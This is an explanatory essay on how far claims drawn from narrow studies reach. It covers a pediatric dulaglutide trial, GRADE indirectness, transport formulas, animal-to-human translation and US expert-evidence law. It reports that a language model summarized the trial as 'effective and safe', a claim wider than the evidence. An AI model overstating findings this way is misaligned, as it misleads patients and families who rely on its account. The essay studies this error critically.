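# How AI advisers should state the reach of narrow scientific findings

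## What a study shows and how far a claim about it reaches

Scientists get their findings from particular people or animals, whom they treat and measure in a particular way for a limited time. Readers mostly want to apply those findings to someone else, such as a patient or a population, or to themselves. That takes an inference, which can be wrong even when the study was sound and its numbers are quoted correctly. Scientists, journalists and expert witnesses have long made such mistakes, for example by presenting a result in mice as a result in people, or the result of one trial as a general truth about a drug. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make them too, and many people now ask these models what a study means for their own case. An *AI adviser* is a language model that someone uses to explain research or to give advice based on it.

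A *finding* is what researchers observed in their own sample, under their own conditions. The *target* is the person, group or situation the user wants to know about. The *reach* of a claim about a finding is the range of people, treatments, outcomes, settings and times that the claim covers. An *extrapolation* applies a finding to a target outside the studied sample. Extrapolation is not wrong in itself, and medicine depends on it because hardly any patients took part in the trials behind their own treatment. An *overgeneralization* is a claim whose reach is wider than the source states or wider than the evidence supports.

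### A trial and a sentence about it

Dulaglutide, sold as Trulicity, is an injection that lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors first used it in adults. *Pediatric diabetes update* (Gujral and Rapaport, 2022) describes the trial that tested it in young people. Investigators at 46 centres in nine countries enrolled 154 patients aged 10 to 17, all with a body-mass index (weight in relation to height) above the 85th percentile for their age and sex. Each patient was randomly assigned a weekly injection of 0.75 mg, 1.5 mg, or placebo. For 26 weeks, neither patients nor investigators knew which injection each patient was getting.

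The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the preceding two or three months. According to the drug's US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, glycated haemoglobin fell by 0.6 percentage points on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher, and rose by 0.6 on placebo. Changes in BMI did not differ between the three groups, and stomach and bowel complaints were more common on the drug. The investigators concluded that dulaglutide at these two doses was better than placebo at improving blood sugar control through 26 weeks, among youths who were taking metformin or basal insulin or neither, without affecting BMI.

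For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) gave the trial's abstract to Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that is now old. Its summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes. Most readers would not question that sentence. The medical news site HCPLive used the same two adjectives in its headline about the trial.

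### The dimensions of reach

A target can differ from a study in several ways at once. A 1982 scheme sorts these differences into units (the people or things studied), treatments, outcomes and settings. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) adds time and mechanism, the causal route from treatment to outcome, which must also work in the target for the finding to hold there. For medical claims it helps to list the comparison separately, because "effective" always means more effective than something.

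| Dimension | In the trial | In the model's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| People | Aged 10 to 17, BMI above the 85th percentile, on metformin, basal insulin, both or neither | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Treatment | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Dulaglutide, at no stated dose |
| Comparison | Placebo | None |
| Outcome | Lower glycated haemoglobin, no effect on BMI | Better glycaemic control, nothing on BMI, "safe" added |
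| Setting | 46 trial centres in nine countries | None |
| Time | 26 weeks | Present tense, no end point |

The investigators, rather than the model, left out some of these limits. Their conclusion refers to "youths" without giving ages and doesn't mention the centres or the BMI threshold. Dropping the phrase about metformin and insulin matters little, since the phrase excludes only patients on other diabetes drugs. Dropping the dose matters more, because adults may take up to 4.5 mg a week and young people only 1.5 mg, but anyone who prescribes the drug will look that up.

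Leaving out the BMI result is more serious. The patients weighed 90.5 kg on average, and many families would hope for weight loss from such a drug. Adults do lose some weight on it. In one 26-week trial that the FDA describes, adults on 1.5 mg did 2.5 kg better on weight than those on placebo. The model's sentence doesn't mention weight, so it doesn't go beyond the trial there, but a reader who knows the adult results will wrongly assume they apply to these patients.

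"Safe" is the only word in the sentence with no counterpart in the trial's conclusion. The FDA does regard the drug's safety and effectiveness as established for patients of ten and over, when it supplements diet and exercise, but it attaches pages of exceptions. Dulaglutide causes thyroid tumours in rats, nobody knows whether it does so in humans, and patients with a family history of one rare thyroid cancer must not take it. An unqualified "safe" is therefore wrong for a teenager with that history. The trial was also small. Only 150 young patients received the drug in the trial and its extension. If a side effect occurs in one patient in a thousand, the chance that none of the 150 will have it is 0.999 to the power 150, or about 86 per cent. A trial of this size can show that common harms are mild, but it can show very little about rare ones.

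Omitting the comparison with placebo matters to a doctor choosing between drugs, because a trial showing that dulaglutide beats placebo doesn't show whether it beats metformin, the usual alternative. One later study, *Exploratory real-world experience with GLP-1 receptor agonists vs. metformin in youth*, compared drugs of dulaglutide's class with metformin in newly diagnosed patients at a single centre. Over 12 months, blood sugar improved about equally in both groups, and BMI fell more on the newer drugs. The study was retrospective and not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, its results are a reason not to read "effective" as "better than what you take now", and not to generalise dulaglutide's null result on BMI to the whole class.

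The finding is also limited in time. After week 26, everybody in the trial knew they were on dulaglutide, and Gujral and Rapaport report that glycated haemoglobin tended to climb again over the following half year, perhaps because the disease was advancing. Type 2 diabetes advances fast in young people. Silva Arslanian, the trial's lead investigator, pointed out in MDedge's *Weekly dulaglutide promising in youth with type 2 diabetes* that in an earlier trial more than half of the youths on metformin lost control of their blood sugar, within a median of 11.5 months. A family that reads only that the drug "is effective" may expect it to go on working, while mentioning the 26 weeks gives them a reason to ask what happens next and to keep the follow-up appointments.

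Checking the table one row at a time can mislead, because the dimensions interact. Findley and colleagues use the example of a survey experiment in Liberia in 2000 on whether an aid programme raised social trust. The result might hold in another year, or for another measure of trust, but not when both change. Similarly, evidence that supports a claim about a slightly longer treatment, or about a slightly higher dose, may not support a claim about a higher dose for five years.

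### Reach, evidence strength and confidence

How widely a claim applies, how well the evidence supports it, and how sure the speaker sounds are separate questions. People often confuse them. When someone objects to how widely a claim is applied, the speaker often responds by changing only how sure they sound.

*Evidence strength* is the degree of support for a claim. Medicine's standard system for grading it is called GRADE. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes its four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Assessors choose a level by considering the risk of bias, disagreement between studies, imprecision, selective publication, and "indirectness", which is the difference between what researchers studied and what the user of the evidence wants to know. GRADE also matches wording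 to certainty. In the version that *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* reproduces, a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. These verbs don't specify whose risk it is.

*Hedges*, such as "may" and "suggests", lower the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its reach. A *scope limit* tells the reader for whom, at what dose, in what setting or for how long researchers showed the finding. The sentence "dulaglutide may help young people with diabetes" sounds more modest than the model's sentence but is wider, because it includes type 1 diabetes, a different disease that the trial did not cover. The sentence "in patients aged 10 to 17, glycated haemoglobin ended up 1.4 points lower on dulaglutide than on placebo after 26 weeks" contains no hedge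 and doesn't need one. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the overly broad claims in the summaries they collected included a "may" or a "suggests".

A claim's reach is distinct from its strength but affects it. To assess indirectness, one of GRADE's five considerations, Guyatt and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, ask assessors to compare the people, intervention, comparison and outcome in the study with those in the target, and to judge how likely each substantial difference is to change the size of the effect. The more likely this is, the stronger the case for marking the evidence down. The same trial can therefore be good evidence about a fourteen-year-old and weak evidence about an eight-year-old. Because strength depends on both the claim and its evidence, widening the claim without adding evidence makes it weaker, whatever tone it is stated in.

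### Internal and external validity

Researchers have distinguished internal from external validity since the 1950s. A study has *internal validity* if the treatment caused the difference observed in the sample, and *external validity* if the causal relationship holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings. Random assignment supports internal validity because it makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, but it does not by itself support external validity. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a study without internal validity may still describe what happened but cannot support claims about causes. Findley and colleagues divide external validity into *generalizability*, which concerns whether a finding from 154 patients holds for the population they came from, and *transportability*, which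 concerns whether it holds for a population they did not come from, such as children under ten. Transportability is usually harder to establish.

The same authors call part of the error sample selection bias. It equals the share of the target population left out of the sample, multiplied by the difference in average effect between those included and those left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kind of patient a trial admits makes up 40 per cent of all patients and gains 1.4 points from a drug, while the other 60 per cent gain 0.9. The trial will show 1.4, but the true average is 1.1, so the bias is 0.6 times 0.5, or 0.3. Running the trial more carefully would not reveal this bias. A further error arises when the measured outcome is a stand-in for the one people care about. The dulaglutide trial measured a blood marker for half a year, while families worry about hearts, eyes and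 kidneys decades later. The FDA accepts that the drug prevents heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, but only in adults at raised risk, based on a trial whose participants were all 50 or older.

### From summarizer to adviser

A language model is a very large set of numbers that developers adjust, using enormous quantities of text, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns grammar, facts and habits of phrasing, including those common in writing about science. In a second stage of training, which makes the model useful for answering questions, people or automated graders rate its answers, and developers adjust the numbers to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters favour confident, broadly applicable answers and that models learn to overgeneralize as a result, though they did not test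 this. The *prompt* is the text a model receives when someone uses it, and it affects the answer without changing the model. It includes the question, perhaps a pasted abstract, and often instructions from the developer that the user never sees.

When a prompt asks only for a summary, it is fairly clear that the model should pass on what the text contains, and Peters and Chin-Yee treat any change in how far a claim reaches as a fault. They also grant that members of the public want to know what results mean for them now, beyond the sample, and an adviser has to deal with such questions. Suppose a father asks whether dulaglutide would help his eight-year-old daughter, who has type 2 diabetes. Repeating the investigators' conclusion word for word would summarize it accurately but answer him badly, because the word "youths" seems to include her and the trial had nobody under ten. Eli Lilly,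 which makes the drug, tells patients it is not known whether dulaglutide is safe and effective below that age.

Or suppose the patient is fifteen, well inside the trial's age range, but has diabetes caused by thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. *Dulaglutide vs insulin in adolescents with thalassaemia-induced diabetes* reports a separate trial in such patients, which found better blood sugar on dulaglutide than on insulin after 24 weeks. An adviser that has access to both trials should start from this one. If it has only the first, it has to tell the patient that the trial concerned another form of diabetes.

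In either case, the adviser can't describe only the study and avoid the question of whether its finding applies to the target. The user has a decision to make and will answer that question with or without help. If the adviser doesn't address it, the judgment falls to the user, who usually knows less than the model about who was in the trial and so is less able to check whether the finding carries over.

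## When it is justified to extrapolate beyond a study

An adviser could avoid bad extrapolations by never making any. It would report what investigators observed in their sample and leave the rest to the user. The argument for this policy runs as follows:

1. A study is direct evidence only about the people who took part, the treatments they received and the outcomes that investigators measured.
2. Any claim about other people therefore goes beyond the evidence.
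3. An adviser should not make claims that go beyond the evidence.
4. So an adviser should make no claim about a user who was not in the study.

Guyatt and colleagues define direct evidence in much the same way. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists generalize from their samples automatically, and often without sufficient evidence. If trained researchers do this without noticing, a strict ban may work better than an appeal to good judgment.

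The argument fails because the meaning of "the evidence" changes partway through. At first it means what investigators observed. But the ban on going beyond the evidence is plausible only if the phrase covers everything that bears on a claim, including other trials, laboratory work and what doctors know about the disease. In that sense, a claim about someone outside the sample can stay within the evidence.

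A strict ban on extrapolating beyond a study would rule out every use of it. A doctor who prescribes dulaglutide to a fifteen-year-old this week is treating someone who wasn't in the trial, in a different year and probably in a different clinic. Even for the trial's own participants, the comparison with placebo ended after week 26. The finding that dulaglutide lowered blood sugar is itself an inference, because the investigators had to estimate from the patients on placebo how the treated patients would have done without the drug.

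Guyatt and colleagues argue that staying silent isn't a safe default, because even very uncertain evidence is a better basis for a decision than none. They describe guideline panels that conclude there is no evidence for a treatment in children when they could have used evidence from adults, as one panel on pancreatitis did for antibiotics. They also note that early enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin in the covid-19 pandemic relied far too heavily on indirect evidence. A rule against extrapolating doesn't help anyone tell these cases apart.

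A list of possible problems doesn't tell a user whether a finding applies to their case. In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that researchers list "threats" to generalization but rarely state the conditions under which a result would carry over. They observe that researchers look prudent when they cite threats but invite attack when they state assumptions. Some psychologists now recommend "constraints on generality" statements to try to get researchers to commit themselves.

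### What has to be true of the target

The philosopher Cartwright, in *Evidence*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that a treatment works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A well-run randomized trial establishes that it worked somewhere. *Knowing what we are talking about* (Cartwright, 2013) argues that concluding "it will work here" requires evidence for two more facts. The treatment must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and at least some people in the new place must have all the *support factors*, the other conditions the treatment needs to have any effect.

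Small classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, but the same policy failed in California, as LSE's *Evidence alone is not enough* recounts. Small classes need more teachers, and California did not have enough good ones.

Cartwright's main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined food for young children with lessons for their mothers. It covered rural districts with about nine million people. Malnutrition fell fast, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three quarters of the fall. Bangladesh then copied the programme. After six years, carers in the programme's areas had learned more about feeding children, but malnutrition was as common there as elsewhere.

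Two things seem to have gone wrong. Families often gave the child the programme's food and passed the child's usual share to somebody else. In rural Bangladesh, men also do the shopping and, in many households, the mother-in-law runs the kitchen, so the programme was teaching women who could not act on what they learned. On paper, both countries had the same policy of teaching the mother and supplying food, but in India it meant extra food for the child and better choices by the person in charge of meals.

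Cartwright also explains why an average effect is hard to apply elsewhere. Suppose a person's outcome Y equals a + βX + W, where X is the treatment, a is that person's starting point, W stands for all the other causes, and β is how much each unit of treatment adds. β depends on which support factors a person has, though people tend to treat it as a constant, and a trial measures only its average over the people enrolled. Barring coincidence, the average will be the same elsewhere only if each combination of support factors is as common there as in the trial, which Cartwright expects to be rare.

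A claim about the direction of an effect requires fewer assumptions than a claim about its size. "Dulaglutide lowers blood sugar in some children of this kind" requires only that the drug can act in the same way and that some of the children have what it needs to work. "It lowers glycated haemoglobin by 1.4 points relative to placebo" also requires the mix of children to match the study's. An adviser can therefore often be justified in applying the direction of a finding to a target even when it would not be justified in quoting the number.

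### The extrapolator's circle

All this requires knowledge of the target, which leads to a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. Suppose researchers know that, in the population they studied, a treatment X changes an intermediate step Z, which changes the outcome Y. To check that the same mechanism operates in the target, they would want to show that X changes Z and Z changes Y there. But anyone who has shown both already knows that X affects Y in the target and no longer needs the original study.

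A method of extrapolation has to work with partial knowledge of the target and allow for the differences that nearly always exist. *Models and mechanisms* presents these as the two basic challenges for any account of extrapolation from animals, and offers comparative process tracing as the answer. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sets out Steel's version. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the population they can study. Then they compare it with the target only at a late bottleneck, a stage close to the outcome through which any effect of the treatment must pass. If changes in the treatment still show up at the bottleneck, differences at earlier stages cannot have blocked them, so researchers don't need to examine every stage.

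Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in several animal species, though not equally in all of them. Liver cancer was also more common in people exposed to it, but many of them carried hepatitis B, a major cause of the same cancer, so the human figures alone could not establish whether aflatoxin was a cause. Researchers therefore looked at whether human bodies process the poison in the way that makes it dangerous in animals, partly by experimenting on human cells. The results supported the conclusion that aflatoxin causes cancer in humans, without a trial that gave it to people.

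The reply works less well for some other cases. Khosrowi points out that people had already eaten aflatoxin, so there were human data to explain. Someone planning a new programme has no such data. Suppose free insecticide-treated bed nets cut malaria in one region. They will do so in another only if people there hang them over beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Where nobody has yet handed out nets, planners can't learn from statistics what people will do with them. They could hand some out to see, but that would mean repeating the study in the new region.

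Khosrowi suggests using more modest evidence. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. The answers may be wrong or self-serving, and they won't yield a percentage, but they can reveal a missing support factor. An AI adviser is well placed to do something similar, since the person asking is usually the target or a close relative. It can ask what other drugs the patient takes, or whether a weekly injection is realistic.

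### Reweighting a trial

Where investigators have measured the characteristics that matter, it is possible to calculate what to expect in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. Their *transport formula* is:

`P*(y|do(x)) = Σz P(y|do(x),z) P*(z)`

P stands for probabilities in the trial population, and P with an asterisk for probabilities in the target population. The outcome is y, the treatment is x, and z is a characteristic such as age group. The vertical bar means "given", and do(x) means that somebody set the treatment, as in an experiment, rather than observing who chose to take it. So P(y|do(x),z) is the probability of the outcome among people in age group z when investigators give them treatment x, which the trial can estimate. The last term is the share of the target population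 in age group z, which a census or a clinic's records can supply. Σz means that these two terms are multiplied for each age group and the results added. The left side is the probability of the outcome if everyone in the target population received the treatment. A drug's benefit is the difference between this probability with the drug and without it.

Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10 percentage points in people under 60 and by 2 points in older people. In a trial where 80 per cent of the patients are under 60, the average benefit is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 points. In a clinic where only 30 per cent are under 60, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 points. Someone who quotes the trial's average to that clinic overstates the benefit by nearly a factor of two, even though the trial was sound and the figure is correct.

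The best estimate for an individual patient is the result for their age group, rather than either average. For a patient of 70, who belongs to the older group, that is 2 points. If the trial left out a patient's age group, the sum has no term for that group, so the formula can't be used to estimate the patient's result, however large the trial was.

The calculation assumes that people of the same age respond in the same way in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail when z is only a proxy for the variable that matters. Suppose nobody recorded age, so researchers group people by language skill, which is correlated with age. The result needs adjusting if New Yorkers differ in skill because they are older, but it should carry over unadjusted if they are the same age and merely learned the language earlier. The recorded data may look the same in both cases, so choosing the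 right calculation requires knowing what causes the difference in skill.

The formula also gives the wrong answer when z is something the drug itself changes, such as a blood marker measured during treatment. Reweighting corrects for differences in how common a factor is, but not for differences in its effect. In Khosrowi's example, extra tuition might add to the benefit of schooling in one place but reduce it in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need help.

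An unmeasured factor can make the estimate even less accurate. Suppose the invented drug works only in people with a certain enzyme, which nobody tested for. In each age group, 80 per cent of trial patients had the enzyme, but only 40 per cent of clinic patients do. The benefit in each age group is then half what the trial showed, and the clinic will see 2.2 points where the formula gives 4.4. Now suppose the drug also raises the risk of people without the enzyme by 5 points. The trial's results would look the same, because larger benefits among the other patients would offset the harm. In the clinic, the drug would do slightly more harm than good.

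| Population | Drug has no effect without the enzyme | Drug adds 5 points of risk without the enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: 80% under 60, 80% with enzyme | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Clinic: 30% under 60, 80% with enzyme | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Clinic: 30% under 60, 40% with enzyme | 2.2 | −0.3 |

*Average cut in risk, in percentage points; a minus sign means that risk rises.*

Randomization offers no protection here because it deals only with hidden differences inside the trial, as *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. Researchers can instead ask how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to turn a benefit into a harm, which *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) treats as a standard question. In the harsher version of the example, the drug does net harm in the clinic once fewer than about 43 per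 cent of patients have the enzyme. A doctor can act on that, for instance by ordering a test for the enzyme.

### How GRADE marks evidence down

Researchers seldom have the data for such calculations, and writers of medical guidelines mostly rely on structured judgment. In GRADE, assessors lower the certainty of the evidence by one level (for example, from high to moderate), or occasionally two, when a mismatch between the studies and the target is likely to change the effect substantially.

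Guyatt and colleagues think differences between populations seldom justify marking down the evidence, because the relative effects of treatments are usually similar across groups of patients. Differences in the treatment matter more often, as do differences in the comparison, especially when a company tests a new drug against a placebo although an effective drug already exists. Differences in outcomes are the most common problem. Drugs that improve a laboratory measurement often turn out not to help patients, and Guyatt and colleagues include blood sugar in diabetes among their examples of such measurements. For the family of a child with diabetes, it may therefore be less safe to extrapolate from glycated haemoglobin to healthy eyes and kidneys than from one group of young patients to another.

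A relative effect can carry over fully to another group even when the absolute benefit does not. The invented heart drug could halve the risk in both age groups, from 20 to 10 per cent in the younger and from 4 to 2 per cent in the older, and the absolute benefit would still be five times larger in the younger group. An adviser that has only a relative effect should look for the user's own starting risk before saying how much difference the treatment will make.

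Whether evidence is direct also depends on who is asking. Investigators in Norway, Poland and Sweden assigned more than 84,000 people to receive or not receive an invitation to a screening colonoscopy. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18 per cent, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. This is direct evidence for a health ministry planning to send out invitations, but indirect evidence for a patient deciding whether to have the procedure, because many of those invited never attended. Among Norwegians who attended, the estimated reduction was 45 per cent, or about 6 cases per 1,000, but this estimate is more open to bias because people who attend may differ from those who don't.

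Findings about harms often apply to new populations more readily than findings about benefits. One team wanted to estimate the bleeding risk for dialysis patients given mechanical heart valves, which require long-term blood thinners. The team pooled five trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients and found that bleeding was about three times as frequent on warfarin as on placebo. Even after lowering its rating because the populations differed, the team had moderate certainty in this evidence, compared with very low certainty in the direct studies.

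Guyatt and Cartwright start from opposite defaults. Under GRADE, most results apply to other groups of patients unless there is a reason to think otherwise, whereas Cartwright wants positive evidence of a shared causal structure each time. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because GRADE's default rests on evidence. Researchers have often looked for differences between subgroups of patients and rarely found real ones. That is a good reason to expect a drug's relative effect to be similar in men and women, or in different hospitals. It doesn't support extrapolating the results of nutrition programmes, and extrapolation from laboratory animals has a much worse record.

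### How often animal results carry over

In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024), Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues gathered 122 reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. Of the 281 therapies whose first animal study was more than ten years old, half had reached some kind of human study, 40 per cent a randomized trial, and 5 per cent regulatory approval. Rates varied a good deal by field. For example, 20 per cent of 15 cancer therapies were approved, compared with 1 per cent of 166 therapies for circulatory diseases, including stroke.

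The same study contains a much more encouraging figure, an 86 per cent "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. For each of 62 therapies, the researchers compared the share of human studies with positive results to the share of animal studies with positive results, then pooled the ratios. The figure is easily misread, but it does not mean that 86 per cent of treatments that work in animals also work in humans. A therapy that succeeded in 80 per cent of animal studies and 40 per cent of human ones could cancel out another with the figures reversed. The researchers also relied on each study's own authors to judge whether its result was positive. In randomized trials, the strictest of the human studies, 50 per cent of results were positive.

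*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, of treatments for acute injuries in rodents and rabbits. A fifth of the studies concerned treatments that went on to human trials. Of 83 drugs that reached human trials and had a traceable outcome, three (3.6 per cent) won approval as new drugs for the injury. That percentage excludes drugs that never reached a human trial, so the share of all tested drugs that won approval must be lower. For the same reason, it is not comparable with the 5 per cent above.

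These figures only approximate the chance that an effect seen in mice also exists in people. Approval rates tend to understate it because a drug can work and still prove too dangerous, while success rates in randomized trials tend to overstate it because only the more promising candidates get that far. Older counts collected in *Animal to human translation* vary similarly. About a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomized trials, and in a comparison of six treatments, animal and human results agreed for three.

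The reasons for failure are often visible in the design of the animal studies. Researchers have tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received the drug about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, and human patients received it after about 19.4 minutes. An adviser explaining a mouse study should therefore start with a low expectation and raise it only for a specific reason, as researchers could with aflatoxin. Judges have also had to decide whether experts can extrapolate from animals to people. In *General Electric v. Joiner*, the US Supreme Court upheld a judge's decision to reject experts' reliance on mouse studies.

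### Naming the bridge

An adviser that applies a finding to a user should be able to state the fact that makes the finding relevant to that person, and what would make it stop applying. For example, trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain laboratory-made antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. It was reasonable to extend those results to later patients because the antibodies neutralize the virus by attaching to its spike protein. But the omicron variants had a changed spike, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized them far less well. The WHO panel then strongly recommended against using the antibodies, without waiting for new trials. The old trials were still sound, but they had become very indirect evidence about people catching the virus by then.

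The father asking about his eight-year-old needs the same kind of answer. The reason to extrapolate would be that dulaglutide lowers blood sugar in the same way in an eight-year-old as in an eleven-year-old, at a dose suited to a smaller body. Evidence that younger children clear the drug differently, or that their diabetes has another cause, would remove that reason. The father can then ask the doctor about these points. If an adviser can find no reason to extrapolate, it has no grounds for a claim about the user. It can still say what evidence would provide one, as the *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* ask researchers to do for their own studies.

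## The gap between data and opinion in expert evidence law

American judges also expect expert witnesses to explain why a finding bears on the case. The issue comes up mostly in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, where plaintiffs must show *general causation*, meaning that the substance can cause the illness in people, before they show that it caused their own. Experiments that would settle the matter are usually unethical, so each side hires scientists who draw conclusions about people from animal, cell and observational studies. A judge decides before trial whether the jury may hear these experts, and plaintiffs whose only causation experts are excluded normally lose the case.

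From the 1920s, American courts widely admitted scientific testimony if its method had won "general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court rejected that as the only test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case in which the plaintiffs blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the manual that federal judges consult on scientific evidence, explains that trial judges became "gatekeepers" who must find testimony both reliable and relevant before admitting it. To judge reliability, the Court suggested asking whether anyone can test the theory or has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, what standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it.

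The Court described relevance as "fit" between the testimony and the dispute. For example, astronomical evidence that the moon was full on a certain night helps a jury decide whether the night was dark, but not whether somebody was likely to behave irrationally that night, unless there is also evidence that full moons affect behaviour. When the Bendectin case went back to the appeals court, the judges said they had "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability", and held that this was not enough.

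### The electrician and the infant mice

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) applied these ideas to extrapolation. Robert Joiner was an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia. He repaired transformers by reaching into the fluid that cooled them, which sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned. In 1991 doctors diagnosed Joiner with small-cell lung cancer. Because he had smoked for about eight years and lung cancer ran in his family, his experts said only that PCBs had "promoted" a cancer that would otherwise have come many years later, if at all.

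Joiner's side relied partly on experiments in which researchers injected massive doses of concentrated PCBs into the stomachs or abdominal cavities of infant mice, which then developed tumours. Joiner was an adult, and the fluid he worked with generally contained no more than 500 parts per million of PCBs. The mice had a different kind of cancer from his. No study had shown that PCBs caused cancer in adult mice, and one of his experts admitted that none had shown it in any other species. The Court objected that Joiner's side had defended the use of animal studies in general without explaining how experts could draw a conclusion about him from these particular ones. It did not rule out all animal evidence.

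The experts also cited four studies of people:

- At an Italian electrical plant, more workers than expected had died of lung cancer, but the investigators saw no grounds for blaming exposure at the plant.
- At a PCB factory in Illinois, deaths from lung cancer were somewhat above the expected number, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it.
- Workers at a Norwegian cable company had significantly more lung cancer. They had been in contact with mineral oil, and the report did not mention PCBs.
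- A group in Japan exposed to PCBs also had significantly more lung cancer, but they had swallowed toxic rice oil and met other possible carcinogens.

The trial judge excluded the experts. An appeals court reversed because it thought exclusions deserve especially strict review. The Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court, holding that appeal judges should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, whether the trial judge admitted or excluded the expert. It accepted that experts commonly extrapolate from existing data. But a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"), and may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

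Justice Stevens agreed with the majority about the standard of review but dissented from how they applied it. In his view, they had found each study inadequate on its own without considering what the studies showed together. Joiner's experts had considered all the studies, along with Joiner's medical records and interviews with him. Stevens noted that the Environmental Protection Agency also assesses risks by weighing all the evidence.

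Stevens has a point about the human studies. Three of the four groups had been exposed to PCBs, and all three had more lung cancer than expected. That pattern is more suggestive than any one of the results alone. But none of these studies separated PCBs from the other likely causes, and combining them doesn't either. The experts could have tried to close that gap by explaining why the other exposures were unlikely to account for the pattern, but the Court objected that they had offered no such explanation.

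### Rule 702 and the burden of proof

The rule behind these cases is Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Since an amendment in 2000, it has set four requirements for the testimony of a qualified expert:

- (a) The expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods.
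- (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

A case can fail on the second requirement alone. A man with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, sued a railway company because he believed his father had brought asbestos fibres home on his work clothes. His two experts assumed heavy exposure, but according to the National Academies, neither knew how much asbestos the father had been exposed to at work or whether any had reached the son. The appeals court upheld judgment for the railway.

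Many judges did not enforce the rule this way. They treated thin data or a misapplied method as a question of *weight*, which the jury decides, rather than admissibility, which the judge decides. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the drafting committee's reporter, traces the confusion partly to *Daubert*. Strict judges could quote its passages on gatekeeping, while lenient ones could quote its remark that cross-examination is the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence.

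The amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 put the burden of proof into the text. The side offering the expert must now show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets all four requirements. In principle this had been the law since 2000, but an outsider could find it only by following a trail of footnotes and earlier cases. The practical difference lies in the question judges put to themselves. A lenient judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find the expert's basis sufficient. Under the amended text, the judge has to be personally persuaded that it probably is. (The committee also reworded the last requirement, to discourage experts from overstating their conclusions.)

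The burden is to show that an opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. The committee points out in its note on the amendment that reliability is a lower standard than correctness, so two experts who contradict each other can both testify. A judge may have to admit an opinion even if they think it is probably wrong.

### One study at a time or all together

An appeals court accepted Stevens's argument in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011). Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, had worked with products containing benzene and developed a rare form of leukaemia. Scientists already accepted that benzene causes the wider family of leukaemias that includes his, but his type was so rare that human studies were unlikely to give a clear result. His expert, a toxicologist, combined several kinds of evidence. Cancers in this family probably start in the same kind of cell, benzene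 damages chromosomes in ways that can lead to them, and the limited human data also suggested a link.

The trial judge found each of these arguments too weak to establish causation and excluded the testimony. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, reversed. It held that the judge was wrong to require each line of evidence to support the conclusion by itself, when the expert had claimed only that they supported it together. Milward eventually lost because he had no admissible evidence that benzene had caused his own illness.

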